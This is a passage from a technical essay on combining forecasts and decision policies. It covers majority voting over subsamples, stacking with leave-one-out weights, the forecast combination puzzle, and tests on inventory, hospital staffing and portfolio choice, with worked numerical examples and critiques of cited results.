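Their simplest example is choosing what fraction of a budget, from 0 to 1, to put into a venture that loses 1 per unit on average. The right fraction is 0, but sample average approximation invests everything if the recorded returns show a profit, which a single enormous gain can cause. If the probability of such a gain falls only as a power of its size, the probability of the wrong decision falls no faster than a power of n, the number of recorded returns. When that power is 2, for instance, doubling n divides the probability of the wrong decision by at most about four.

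When the list of possible solutions is limited, the method solves the problem on K subsamples of b records each and picks the most frequent solution. The enormous gain appears in only a fraction b/n of the subsamples, where n is the total number of records. With 1,000 records and subsamples of 10, it can affect about 1% of the votes. A wrong solution would win only if many subsamples went wrong separately.

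A simplified case shows why the risk falls so fast. Divide the data into separate blocks of b records, and suppose that each block gives the wrong answer with probability 0.3. The chance that at least half of them are wrong is then at most exp(−0.08 × number of blocks). This bound is 0.03% for 100 blocks and about one in nine million for 200, so doubling the data squares the bound. Qian and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound for overlapping subsamples, with an added term that shrinks exponentially in K.

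The guarantee requires that subsamples produce some good solution more often than any bad one. If a bad solution is the most common, voting makes it more likely to be chosen. The number of records, n, must also be large relative to the subsample size, b. In their experiments on problems of this kind, Qian and colleagues set b to the larger of 10 and n/200. A seller with 20 records would then have only two separate blocks of ten, which is too few for the bound to be useful.

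For continuous decisions, a candidate gets a vote from each subsample on which its objective value is close to the lowest. Qian and colleagues proved the exponential bound for a version that trains candidates on one half of the data and evaluates them on the other. Using all the data for both steps worked better in their experiments, but for that version they proved only that the risk eventually vanishes, and only for a limited set of solutions.

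Averaging invests in proportion to the votes. If 30% of subsamples favor the losing venture, averaging invests 30% of the budget and loses 0.3, while voting invests nothing. If 60% favor it, averaging loses 0.6 and voting loses 1. Voting therefore does better than averaging when the majority is right and worse when it is wrong. Voting also avoids compromises that can't be carried out, such as opening half a warehouse.

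Qian and colleagues compared averaging with voting on neural networks with four hidden layers, using the same subsample size and number of networks for both. The noise had extreme values whose frequency depended on a shape parameter. Averaging the networks' predictions gave lower error than voting at a shape of 2.1, where the variance is finite, but higher error at 1.1, where the variance is infinite. With normal noise, voting had about the same average error as a single network at four layers and did better than a single network at greater depths.

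On six real datasets, Qian and colleagues found that large errors were much rarer with voting than with a single network on three, and about as common on the other three. The version that split the data did worse than a single network, probably because each half was too small. They also tested five decision problems, including supply networks and portfolios, with extreme values built in. Voting clearly beat sample average approximation on four. On the fifth, which had several equally good solutions, the simple vote did slightly worse at small sample sizes because votes were divided among the good solutions. Approval voting avoided this problem.

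These results support voting over averaging when rare extremes cause most of the error, but much less so when the noise is mild.

### Decisions under constraints

Averaging is of little use when constraints rule out blends, as in a choice between two driving routes, or when the payoff is linear and only the mean matters. *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents other ways to combine candidates for such problems. In its setting, the payoff is a weighted sum of d quantities the decision-maker controls, such as the amounts invested in d shares. The weights are unknown, and the set of permitted actions can have any shape.

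In their first method, each candidate is a model that predicts the weights and recommends the permitted action with the highest predicted payoff. In each case, the ensemble follows the model that predicts the highest payoff for its own recommendation.

Following the model with the highest prediction, without correction, favors overestimates. Suppose two models recommend actions that are each worth 10, and each model independently predicts 8 or 12 with equal probability. Both are right on average, but the higher of the two predictions averages 11. Globus-Harris and colleagues correct for this by grouping cases by which model makes the highest prediction and what that model recommends. If a model's predictions in a group are off on average, the algorithm adds the average error to them and checks again. Every correction lowers the model's squared error, so the process must end.

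After these corrections, the ensemble's average payoff is at least the highest payoff predicted in each case, averaged over all cases, up to a small error. This can be well above what the best single model earns if different models are good in different cases. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the original policies, because lower squared error does not ensure better decisions, and a corrected model can earn less than the original did.

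The second method guarantees a policy that does at least about as well on average as every candidate, and it needs only the candidates' recommended actions. It trains a single new model of the weights and corrects it on groups of cases defined by the model's own actions and by each candidate's actions. For example, one group might contain all cases in which the second candidate puts 20% to 30% of the money into a certain share. Once the model's predictions are right on average in every group, they give the correct average payoff for each candidate's policy and for its own. The model always chooses the action with the highest predicted payoff, so its average payoff is at least as high as every candidate's, up to a small error. A similar guarantee holds within each group, though the error is larger in rare groups.

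The error terms show how much data this may take. If the unknown weights lie between −1 and 1 and the corrections stop at a tolerance of ε, the ensemble may fall short of the best original policy by up to

$$4d\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With ten shares, limiting the shortfall to 1, a tenth of the largest possible payoff, requires ε = 0.000625. Measuring average errors that precisely takes on the order of 1/ε², or 2.6 million, records. This is the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice. But the proofs assume the distribution of cases is known, and someone with only 20 records would mostly be adjusting the model to fit noise.

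Both methods outperformed the initial models in controlled experiments by Globus-Harris and colleagues. The first often reached the best possible predictions, while the second was faster. The 2025 conference version of the paper adds that the guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

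## The cost of estimating the weights

Most guarantees for averaging and voting treat all candidates alike. When some candidates are better than others, unequal weights can beat equal ones. But the decision-maker has to estimate those weights, usually from the same few records used to produce the candidates, and errors in the estimates can hurt performance more than better weights would improve it.

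### Weights fitted to the training data

Suppose the baker has only the first sample of five days and wants to combine the constant order of 52 with the polynomial, giving the polynomial weight w and the constant weight 1 − w. The polynomial matches demand exactly on all five days, so the combined order's error is 1 − w times the constant's, and the average training cost is 4.2(1 − w). This is lowest at w = 1, so the baker would drop the constant and follow the polynomial, which orders 207 loaves on a day with five hours of sun.

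*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) describes the same problem for least-squares models in which each model contains all the terms of the smaller ones. Minimising training error over the weights puts all the weight on the largest model, because any average of these models is a function the largest one could have produced, so no average can fit the training data better. With other kinds of candidates, minimising training error still shifts weight towards those that overfit most, though less extremely, because training error understates their true error the most.

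### Leave-one-out weights

The usual cure is to compare the candidates on cases outside their training data. Leaving out one record at a time makes this possible without permanently giving up any data:

1. Remove one record, train every candidate on the other n − 1, and note each candidate's error on the removed record.
2. Do this for all n records, which gives a table of errors with n rows and K columns.
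3. Find the weights that minimise the average cost of the combined errors, subject to limits on the weights.
4. Retrain every candidate on all n records and combine them with these weights.

Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife model averaging*, use squared error and require non-negative weights that add up to one. ("Jackknife" is an older name for leaving out one record at a time.) If $e_{ik}$ is candidate k's leave-one-out error on record i, the third step minimises

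$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big(\sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2.$$

This is a convex quadratic function of the weights, so it has no false minima, and standard software finds the answer almost instantly.

Least-squares models don't need retraining for each record, because the leave-one-out error is the ordinary error divided by $1-g_i$. Here $g_i$ is how much the prediction for record i changes when that record's outcome changes by one unit. For the mean of the baker's five demands, which is 51, $g_i$ is one fifth. On the day with demand of 44, the ordinary error is 7, so the leave-one-out error is 7/0.8 = 8.75. A model that overfits has values of $g_i$ close to one, so this division raises its errors the most.

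The next table shows the baker's leave-one-out orders. For each day, the constant order is the midpoint of the two middle demands on the other four days, and the polynomial passes through those four demands.

| Hours of sun | Demand | Constant | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 51 | −33 |
| 1 | 44 | 53.5 | 65.3 |
| 2 | 57 | 49.5 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 47 | 53.5 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 55 | 49.5 | −30 |
| Average cost | | 6.0 | 45.3 |

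The two orders miss demand in the same direction every day, and the one from the polynomial misses by more. Any positive weight on the polynomial raises the cost, so the best non-negative weight is zero.

If the baker allows negative weights, a weight of −0.07 on the polynomial lowers the average leave-one-out cost from 6.0 to 5.2. But this weight suits only the errors of these five days. On a day with five hours of sun, the baker would order about 41 loaves using the combination, which is nine too few, but only two too many using the constant. Leave-one-out errors test each candidate on days it was not fitted to, but weights chosen to minimise those errors can still overfit.

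The same steps work for the newsvendor cost, which is also convex. Lu and Su (*Jackknife model averaging for quantile regressions*, 2015) use leave-one-out weights for models that predict a quantile, whose loss is the newsvendor cost up to a constant factor. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) covers a wider range of asymmetric costs and leaves out groups of records instead of single ones. Cui and colleagues also use leave-one-out weights that add up to one, but their limits on each weight can extend below zero and above one, so the combined order can lie outside the range of the candidates' orders.

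These methods are forms of *stacking*. In 1992 Wolpert proposed feeding the candidates' predictions into a second model. In 1996 Breiman made this practical by using a weighted sum as the second model, with non-negative weights chosen by cross-validation. In his experiments, the stack had a lower squared error than the candidate with the lowest cross-validation error. Hansen and Racine's paper added a theory, though they learned of both earlier papers only after submitting it.

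As the number of records, n, grows, the squared error of an average with leave-one-out weights provably approaches the lowest that any average of the same candidates can reach. The theorem requires independent records, limits the number of candidates of each size, and assumes that no candidate is exactly right. It doesn't give the n needed to get close to that minimum.

One test used wage data from 526 American workers and 30 candidate models. With 100 workers to learn from, choosing the single model with the lowest leave-one-out error gave a prediction error 7% higher than averaging with estimated weights. With 500 workers, the difference was 1%. In a second test, the 11 candidates included a model with 64 coefficients, and at 100 workers selection had an error 2% lower than averaging. An earlier averaging method, which relies on the largest model's estimate of the noise, had 4.5 times the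 error there. The comparison did not include equal weights.

Selecting a single model is also subject to estimation error, because the choice depends on the sample. Chen, Klusowski and Tan proved that for nested least-squares models with normal noise of known variance, a form of stacking has a strictly lower expected error than the model that common selection criteria pick. The result requires the models to differ by at least three terms each, and the method adds a penalty for the size of the models in the average. Stacking can shrink a term, while selection can only keep it in full or drop it. The gain is largest when the signal is weak relative to the noise.

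### What each free weight costs

For squared error, we can work out the cost of a wrong weight exactly. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of two candidates on a new case, measured against the recorded outcome. With weight w on the first, the combined error is $e_2+w(e_1-e_2)$. Its mean square is a quadratic in w with its minimum at the best weight w*, so

$$\text{mean squared error}(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2D^2,$$

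where $V^*$ is the lowest error any weight can reach and $D^2$ is the mean squared difference between the two candidates' outputs. For unbiased candidates, $V^*$ is a variance.

Finding the weight from n held-out cases amounts to regressing $-e_2$ on $e_1-e_2$, with the weight as the slope. In large samples, the variance of that slope is about $V^*/(nD^2)$. Multiplying by $D^2$ gives the expected cost of estimating one free weight, and the same argument applies to K candidates, which have K − 1 free weights if the weights must add up to one:

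$$\text{cost of estimation}\approx\frac{(K-1)V^*}{n}.$$

The error added by estimating the weight does not depend on how far apart the candidates are. If they are far apart, a wrong weight adds more error, but the data also determine the weight more precisely.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare this cost with what the best weights would gain over equal ones. For two candidates the gain is $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2D^2$. If their errors are uncorrelated with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the two amounts are equal at

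$$n=\frac{4v_1v_2}{(v_1-v_2)^2}.$$

If two policies have uncorrelated errors with variances of 100 and 150, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. These weights give the average an error variance of 60, which is 2.5 lower than the 62.5 from equal weights. Estimating the weights from n held-out cases adds about 60/n to the variance, so it beats equal weighting only with more than 60/2.5 = 24 cases.

| Error variances | Best weight on the better candidate | Gain over equal weights | Break-even n | Break-even n with shared noise |
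|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 | 0.80 | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 and 150 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 24 | 64 |
| 100 and 110 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 440 | 1,280 |

For the case in the last row, a shop with weekly records would need more than eight years of held-out data before estimating the weights lowered the error, and even perfect weights would lower it by only 0.2%.

The last column is more realistic for a seller because it adds shared demand noise with variance 100 to every candidate's error. The gain stays the same, but $V^*$ rises by 100 and the weights become harder to estimate.

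The formula is a large-sample approximation that underestimates the added error when data are scarce. If the errors are jointly normal, estimating the weights adds exactly $(K-1)V^*/(n-K)$ to the lowest possible error. With two candidates, this correction raises each break-even point by only two cases. With ten candidates and 20 held-out cases, however, estimation adds 90% to the lowest possible error, twice the 45% that the approximation gives. Leave-one-out errors are a further complication because their training sets overlap, so the errors aren't independent.

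### Rates for selecting and combining

Another measure of the error added by estimating the weights is the lowest excess error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. Tsybakov (2003) found this minimum for three tasks: matching the best single candidate, matching the best weights that are non-negative and add up to at most one, and matching the best weights of any size. *Aggregation for Gaussian regression* (Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp, 2007) extended the results to data with fixed inputs. The table gives the minimum for each task, up to constant factors.

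| Task | Excess error | n = 20, K = 10 | n = 20, K = 100 | n = 1,000, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | log K / n | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| Best non-negative weights | K/n if K ≤ √n, otherwise √(log(1 + K/√n)/n) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Best weights of any size | K/n | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

Because the constants are missing, only large differences between the numbers are meaningful. With 20 cases and 100 candidates, estimating free weights adds too much error to be useful, while estimating non-negative weights adds far less. With 1,000 cases and ten candidates, requiring non-negative weights no longer lowers the rate.

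Selection adds the least estimation error, but it aims only to match the best single candidate. This advantage is of little use if the best mixture is much better than every candidate. Bunea and colleagues therefore conclude that none of the three tasks is best in general. They also construct one method that comes close to all three rates by penalizing the number of candidates that receive any weight. Its guarantee is slightly weaker because it multiplies the target's error by a factor a little above one.

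The rates apply to candidates that are fixed in advance, for example because an analyst trained them on separate data. They don't include how much worse the candidates become when some records are used to estimate the weights instead of to train the candidates. Equal weights don't have to be estimated, but more data don't bring them any closer to the best combination.

### The forecast combination puzzle

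Economists have long found that a plain average of several forecasts often beats an average with estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson compared many ways of weighting economic forecasts and found that the best often made little or no use of past performance.

Elliott and Liao tested this on a survey of professional forecasters, using predictions of American GDP from 1968 to 2019. They took every group of three forecasters who had made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods, which gave 6,648 groups, many of them overlapping. Estimated weights always had the lower error on the data used for fitting, as they must, but equal weights did better out of sample in about half of the groups. A newer test, in *The Simulacrum* (2026), had a similar result. Its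 neural network, trained to combine two families of forecasting models, beat the plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that theory had missed this because the standard derivation treats the weights as fixed, whereas estimated weights vary from sample to sample. If the weights are independent of the new forecasts, this variation increases the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If the weights and forecasts come from the same data, the combination can be biased when every forecast is unbiased, because the weight may tend to be high when the forecast it multiplies is too high.

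Claeskens and colleagues then simulated two forecasts and estimated the weights from 30 observations. When the forecasts were about equally good, the estimated best weights gave an error variance 3% to 4% higher than equal weights did, close to the 1/30 (about 3.3%) that the large-sample formula predicts. When one forecast was much better than the other, the estimated weights lowered the error variance by up to about 15%.

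Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from better weights are also small. If good weights usually reduced error by 20%, a 3% increase from estimating them would hardly matter. Elliott and Liao found that the gains are usually small. The forecasters in the survey had similar error variances and mostly high, positive correlations. When Elliott and Liao drew random correlations, with equal variances and no negative values for the correlations or the best weights, the best weights usually improved on equal ones by less than 5%. With seven forecasters, estimating the weights from 100 observations increases error by about 6%, which exceeded the gain in nearly all of the draws. With 200 observations, the increase from estimation still exceeded the gain in 90% of the draws.

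*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) argues that estimation error is only part of the explanation, since changes in the economy can also make past performance a poor guide to the best weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that moderately different weights near the best ones give almost the same accuracy, and that variation in the underlying models easily hides the difference. In many reported wins for equal weights, there may therefore be no real difference in accuracy. Smith and Wallis likewise judged that the advantage of the simple average in one of Stock and Watson's examples was too small to matter in practice.

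There is also evidence against equal weights. In the simulations of *Least-squares forecast averaging*, estimated weights had a much lower maximum regret, meaning that their worst case was less bad. Equal weighting also gives a terrible candidate as much weight as any other. If the baker averages the constant and the polynomial equally, the order for a five-hour day is about 130 loaves. *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out that Elliott and Liao's analysis still assumes unbiased forecasts, which a decision-maker with a mixed set of candidates may not have.

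*Forecast combinations* summarises Blanc and Setzer's account of the puzzle, in which choosing the weights is another learning problem. Equal weights underfit because they ignore differences between candidates, while estimated weights overfit. With few records and similar candidates, underfitting usually adds less error than overfitting.

### Overfitting a validation set

Machine-learning researchers usually call the held-out data for choosing weights a *validation set*. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues built ensembles for 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. They trained candidate networks on 800 images and used the other 200 to build the ensemble, repeatedly adding whichever network lowered the validation loss most. They then retrained the chosen networks on all 1,000 images. These ensembles classified 76.8% of test images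 correctly on average, compared with 70.6% for a single network of the same size.

However, a test that takes little compute had reduced the candidates from more than 250 pre-trained networks to 15 before the main training. When Mustafa and colleagues instead trained all the specialist networks and let the selection procedure choose among them, test accuracy fell slightly. With 200 images, the measured accuracy of a network that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about three percentage points. Among hundreds of candidates, some will score well by luck, and the procedure tends to select those.

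*Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues, 2024) used seven collections of datasets to compare many ways of combining trained models. The paper scaled the log loss so that the model with the best validation score had a loss of 1. A value above 1 therefore means that the combination did worse than that single model. The table shows the results for three of the collections.

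| Method | Text classifiers | Image classifiers (small set) | Tabular regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all models | 0.91 | 4.79 | 1.33 |
| Linear stacking | 0.76 | 1.40 | 3.15 |
| Stacking with boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.80 | 3.04 | 1.63 |
| Adding one model at a time | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Neural network that sets the weights | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Equal weights did worse than selection on four of the seven collections. The forecasters' advice to use a plain average therefore doesn't apply to an unfiltered pool of models, because an automated search produces some failures, while professional forecasters are all reasonably good. But flexible combiners overfitted, and boosted trees did worse than selection on six of the seven collections.

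The network in the last row sets different weights for each case. Pineda Arango and colleagues hid a random subset of the candidates at each training step to keep the network from relying on a single candidate. The network beat selection on five collections, and adding one model at a time beat selection on six. The results varied widely between datasets, so small differences in the table mean little.

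*Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) applied cross-validated, non-negative weights to about 15 very different candidates. The combination ranked first among ten methods on 57% of datasets with fewer than 500 cases and on 89% of those with more than 5,000. A guarantee to match or beat every candidate, which the paper claims for its combination, can hold only up to an estimation error. On one dataset with 500 cases, the combination was right 61% of the time, while CatBoost, a tree-based method among its candidates, was right 73% of the time. Estimation error is probably not the only reason for such failures, because the combination also lost to CatBoost, by 45% to 63%, on a dataset with 6,000 cases, where estimating 15 weights should add almost no error.

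### Limits on the weights and shrinkage

Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights and then settled on requiring them to be non-negative. Ting and Witten (1999) report that this requirement was crucial for stacking to beat the best single model. If the weights also add up to one, the combined output always lies between the lowest and highest candidate outputs. Hansen and Racine give another reason to constrain the weights when the models are nested regressions. Averaging multiplies each term that only the larger models contain by the total weight on those models. A negative total would reverse the term's sign, as the baker's weight of −0.07 did, and a total above one would exaggerate the term. In either case, some other choice of weights is always at least as good.

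The restriction can also leave the variance higher than it needs to be. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 400 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance would stay at 100 instead of falling to 80. By the large-sample formula, estimating the unrestricted weight would do better than the restriction after about four cases, or nine with shared noise of variance 100.

Smith and Wallis recommend the simpler rule of ignoring the correlations and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. In the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, this rule raised the error variance by at most about 1% when equal weights were nearly best. When the forecasts were very unequal, it lowered the error variance by up to 14%, almost as much as estimating the best weights did.

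Another remedy is to move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. Let G be the gain that the best weights would bring over equal weights, and P the cost of estimating them. If the estimates are right on average, moving a fraction s of the way gives an expected loss, relative to the best weights, of

$$(1-s)^2G+s^2P.$$

The loss is lowest at $s=G/(G+P)$, where it equals $GP/(G+P)$. This is smaller than both G, the loss with equal weights, and P, the loss with fully estimated weights. For the candidates with variances of 100 and 150 and ten held-out cases, G is 2.5 and P is 6, so the best fraction is 0.29 and the loss is 1.8. In practice G is unknown, so s must also be estimated, which reduces the advantage somewhat.

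Elliott and Liao tested several of these remedies by simulation, with seven forecasters and 100 observations for estimating the weights. In one case, two forecasters made unrelated errors and the other five made nearly identical errors. In the other, six made unrelated errors and only the seventh was redundant. The best weights in both cases ignore the redundant forecasters and average the rest.

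| Weights | Mean squared error, five redundant | Mean squared error, one redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, if known | 1.500 | 1.167 |
| Estimated by least squares | 1.596 | 1.242 |
| Equal | 1.715 | 1.183 |
| Estimated, then shrunk towards equal | 1.689 | 1.181 |
| Inverse of each forecaster's mean squared error | 1.715 | 1.185 |
| Equal weights on the subset with the lowest past error | 1.528 | 1.232 |

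When five of the seven forecasters were redundant, estimated weights beat equal weights despite the added estimation error, and dropping forecasters worked better still. When only one was redundant, there was so little to gain that even searching for the best subset added more error than it removed. Shrinkage did slightly better than equal weights in both cases, but with five redundant forecasters it stayed too close to equal weights. Inverse-error weights did no better than equal weights because all seven forecasters were equally accurate, and only the correlations between their errors showed which were redundant.

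## Tests on simulated and real decisions: inventory, staffing and portfolios

Cui and colleagues tested their averaging method on simulated newsvendor problems and on hospital staffing. Because the method estimates its weights, these tests also indicate how badly such weights can overfit. Finance researchers have run similar tests on portfolios, which investors often have to choose using short records of returns.

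### Orders that depend on a feature

In the main simulation, demand depends on a single feature, and the curve of average demand against that feature has a hump. Being one unit short costs three times as much as having one left over. Three policies are trained on the same n records. One is linear, so it can't fit the hump, but it changes little from sample to sample. The other two, which overfit, are a support vector machine that fits a flexible curve and a neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Cui and colleagues drew 1,000 samples at each sample size and measured every policy's cost on n new cases per sample.

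| n | Linear policy | Support vector machine | Neural network | Average, on new data | Average, on the data that set its weights | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.69 | 39.52 | 39.96 | 29.07 | 24.25 | 16.25 |
| 50 | 28.66 | 27.94 | 27.71 | 21.88 | 19.39 | 16.32 |
| 100 | 31.85 | 21.86 | 20.61 | 18.96 | 17.50 | 16.26 |
| 500 | 29.63 | 17.38 | 17.00 | 15.88 | 15.92 | 16.37 |

With 20 records, the averaged policy cost 27% less on new data than the network, whose training cost of 11.31 was misleading. The linear policy alone would have given a seller nearly all of that saving, since it cost only 2% more than the averaged policy.

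Averaging helped most with 40 to 70 records, where the averaged policy cost about 20% less than the best candidate. At 50 records the three candidates cost about the same, but the linear policy's excess cost came mainly from bias, while that of the other two came mainly from variance. Averaging works best when candidates are similar in quality but make different kinds of errors. By 500 records the gain had fallen to 7%.

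The weights also overfitted. In the leave-one-out test on the 20 records used to set its weights, the averaged policy cost 30% less than the linear policy, but on new data it cost only 2% less. The network's leave-one-out cost was almost the same as its cost on new data (40.18 and 39.96), so the rise in the averaged policy's cost from 24.25 to 29.07 probably comes from fitting the weights. The method had only two free weights to choose, but its limits at this sample size let each candidate's weight range from about −3 to 4. The gap was much smaller with 100 records and had disappeared with 500.

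The average in this simulation includes the linear policy, which is stable, so it only partly tests the case that Cui and colleagues' theorem on excess variance covers, averaging overfitting policies. Averaging only the support vector machine and the network would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report that result. It also doesn't report results for equal weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on estimating the weights.

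### Errors in the simulated costs

The costs in the table can't come from the demand model the paper describes. In that model, the standard deviation of demand never exceeds 5. With normal demand and these unit costs, the lowest possible expected cost is 1.27 times the standard deviation, so it is at most 6.4 for any value of the feature and averages 1.95 over all values. The costs in the table are about 16, which would require an average standard deviation of about 13.

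The average also has a lower cost than the supposed optimum, at 15.89 against 16.33 with 400 records and 15.88 against 16.37 with 500. No policy can have a lower expected cost than the true optimum, and luck is very unlikely to explain the difference over 1,000 repetitions of several hundred cases each.

The linear policy's costs are odd as well. With 90 records, its leave-one-out cost was 28.77, but its cost on new data was 32.63. The first estimates the cost of a policy learned from 89 records and the second of one learned from 90, so they should be almost equal over 1,000 repetitions.

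The scale of demand or some other part of the set-up must therefore differ from the paper's description. The ranking of the policies may still be right, since they were all tested on the same data, but I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gains.

### Orders without features

Cui and colleagues also ran simpler simulations in which demand does not depend on any features. Its mean is 60 and its standard deviation is 10, and the right order is 66.7. Each candidate policy fits an assumed type of distribution to the records and orders the corresponding quantile.

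In one of these simulations, both candidates order too little on average. When there are enough records to estimate the weights well, the method gives the better candidate a weight above one and the other a negative weight. For example, if the two order 65.7 and 60.7 on average, weights of 1.2 and −0.2 bring the average order to 66.7. This correction is possible because the two candidates are biased by different amounts.

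In another simulation, one candidate correctly assumes normal demand and the other wrongly assumes a chi-square distribution. Averaging them reduced variance enough to lower the cost below that of the correct candidate, although the average order moved slightly further from the right one. The wrong candidate is still very good, because a chi-square distribution with a mean of 60 leads to an order of about 67.0, close to the right one, and fitting it requires estimating one number instead of two. The result supports adding a simple candidate that is nearly right, but provides little evidence about adding one that is badly wrong.

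Finally, Cui and colleagues compared all ten pairs of five candidates, each learned from 120 records. Pairs whose orders were further apart gained more from averaging, and distance explained 74% of the variation in the gain. This agrees with their Proposition 5, in which the maximum gain rises with distance, but their measure of the gain exaggerates the pattern. It averages the savings relative to each of the two candidates, so including a bad candidate increases it. One of the five assumes exponential demand and orders about 83 units, at an expected cost of about 23.3. If the method gave this candidate no weight and used only a perfect one, at a cost of 12.7, it would save 45% relative to the first and nothing relative to the second. The measured gain would be about 23%, although averaging had not improved on the better candidate.

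### Staffing a hospital

For a test on real data, Cui and colleagues used daily bed occupancy at a London hospital trust from April to October 2020. They assumed that every three patients need one nurse and that a missing nurse costs 2.5 times as much as a spare one. The policies could use 14 features, based on the day of the week, demand on the previous three days and a summary of the previous week. They trained the policies on about 70% of the 175 usable days and tested them on the rest.

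The average combined 11 candidates and had a mean cost of 5.15 on the test days. The best candidate, a quadratic rule with a penalty on large coefficients, cost 5.52. The saving is therefore 6.7%. (The paper's text gives 7.18%, which is the same difference divided by 5.15 instead of 5.52.)

Most of the saving came from the expensive days.

| Daily cost | Best candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2.04 | 2.27 |
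| Median | 3.96 | 3.86 |
| 75th percentile | 8.12 | 6.49 |
| Mean | 5.52 | 5.15 |

This comparison is unfair to the averaged policy in one respect. The figure of 5.52 belongs to the single candidate that turned out best on the test days, but a hospital would have had to pick a candidate in advance.

The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one split of one hospital's data. Cui and colleagues mention 119 training days, which would leave 56 for testing. Based on the spread of daily costs, the standard error of a policy's mean cost over 56 independent days is very roughly 0.6, which is larger than the 0.37 difference between the two policies. Both policies faced the same days, so the difference is more precise than either mean, but consecutive days in a hospital are not independent. They give no standard error for the difference.

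They also averaged smaller sets of candidates and reported the best set of each size. In their table, the lowest cost, 5.03, came from a set of four, but the text names a different set of three. They ranked the sets by their cost on the test days, and there are 330 ways to choose four candidates out of 11, so some sets will do well by luck. Because the table contains only the best set of each size, we also can't conclude that averages of any size beat the best candidate. Even when chosen this way, no set did more than about 2% better than the average of all 11.

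That best set of four included the two worst candidates in the test. Sample average approximation cost 32.91 by itself, and a method that weights past days by their similarity to the current one cost 28.37. Sample average approximation ignores the features and recommends the same number of nurses every day. Giving it positive weight pulls the other recommendations towards that number, and giving it negative weight pushes them away from it. A poor policy can therefore improve an average if its weight is well chosen. With equal weights, these two candidates would probably have raised the cost considerably.

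### Mixing an estimated portfolio with an equal split

An investor who dislikes risk can choose the portfolio with the highest expected return minus a penalty for variance. Markowitz showed in 1952 how to calculate this portfolio from the means, variances and covariances of the assets' returns. With 25 assets, there are 350 of these numbers to estimate, and ten years of monthly records provide only 120 returns per asset. Portfolios based on these estimates tend to overfit. The simplest alternative is to split the money equally among the assets, which finance researchers call the 1/N rule. The equal split uses no data, so it does not vary from sample to sample, but it is usually biased.

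Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, combined the equal split with an estimated portfolio. Let A be the equal split's expected loss relative to the true best portfolio, and B the same loss for an unbiased estimated portfolio. The trade-off is the same as in shrinking estimated weights towards equal ones, so the best weight on the estimated portfolio is δ = A/(A + B), which gives an expected loss of AB/(A + B).

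Tu and Zhou applied the idea to the Markowitz portfolio and to three refinements that other researchers designed to cope with estimation error. They simulated 10,000 datasets with 25 assets, using a model in which three common factors drive returns and some assets are mispriced. The table shows risk-adjusted returns in per cent per year. The equal split earned 3.85 and the true best portfolio earned 14.60.

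| Estimated rule | 120 months, alone | 120 months, combined | 480 months, alone | 480 months, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | −81.09 | 3.84 | 1.39 | 8.44 |
| Jorion | −7.85 | 5.79 | 7.65 | 4.17 |
| MacKinlay and Pastor | 1.78 | 1.86 | 3.09 | 3.12 |
| Kan and Zhou | 1.61 | 5.09 | 7.96 | 7.57 |

With 120 months of data, combining the Markowitz portfolio with the equal split avoided the very large loss that the Markowitz portfolio made alone, but earned no more than the equal split alone. The best value of the combining weight δ was 15.7%, which by the formula would have given a return of about 5.5. The estimates of δ averaged 20.6% and varied widely between samples, and these errors eliminated the entire gain. When one of the two policies is this unstable, errors in estimating even one weight can substantially reduce returns.

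Combining made Jorion's rule much worse at 480 months because the estimated weight on it averaged only 12%, while the best weight was 65%. At 120 months, the estimated weight on the MacKinlay and Pastor rule was too high, averaging 97% when the best weight was 28.5%, so combining hardly changed that rule. Tu and Zhou had exact formulas for the best weight on the Markowitz rule and the Kan and Zhou rule, but had to use cruder approximations for Jorion's rule and the MacKinlay and Pastor rule. For the latter, they found that a fixed weight of 50% worked better on real data than the estimated weight.

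The equal split is also harder to beat in some markets than in others. In a second simulation, with one common factor and no mispricing, the equal split was close to the best portfolio, and no combination matched it with 120 months of data. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that in a one-factor model whose other risks can be diversified away, the equal split becomes optimal as the number of assets grows. They also find that when there are few assets, combining the equal split with estimated rules can do better than the equal split alone.

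Tu and Zhou tested portfolio rules on seven real datasets, using the latest 120 months of data at each date. The Markowitz portfolio had a negative risk-adjusted return on six of the seven. Combining Kan and Zhou's rule with the equal split gave a positive risk-adjusted return on all seven. The combination beat the equal split on five datasets and Kan and Zhou's rule alone on six.

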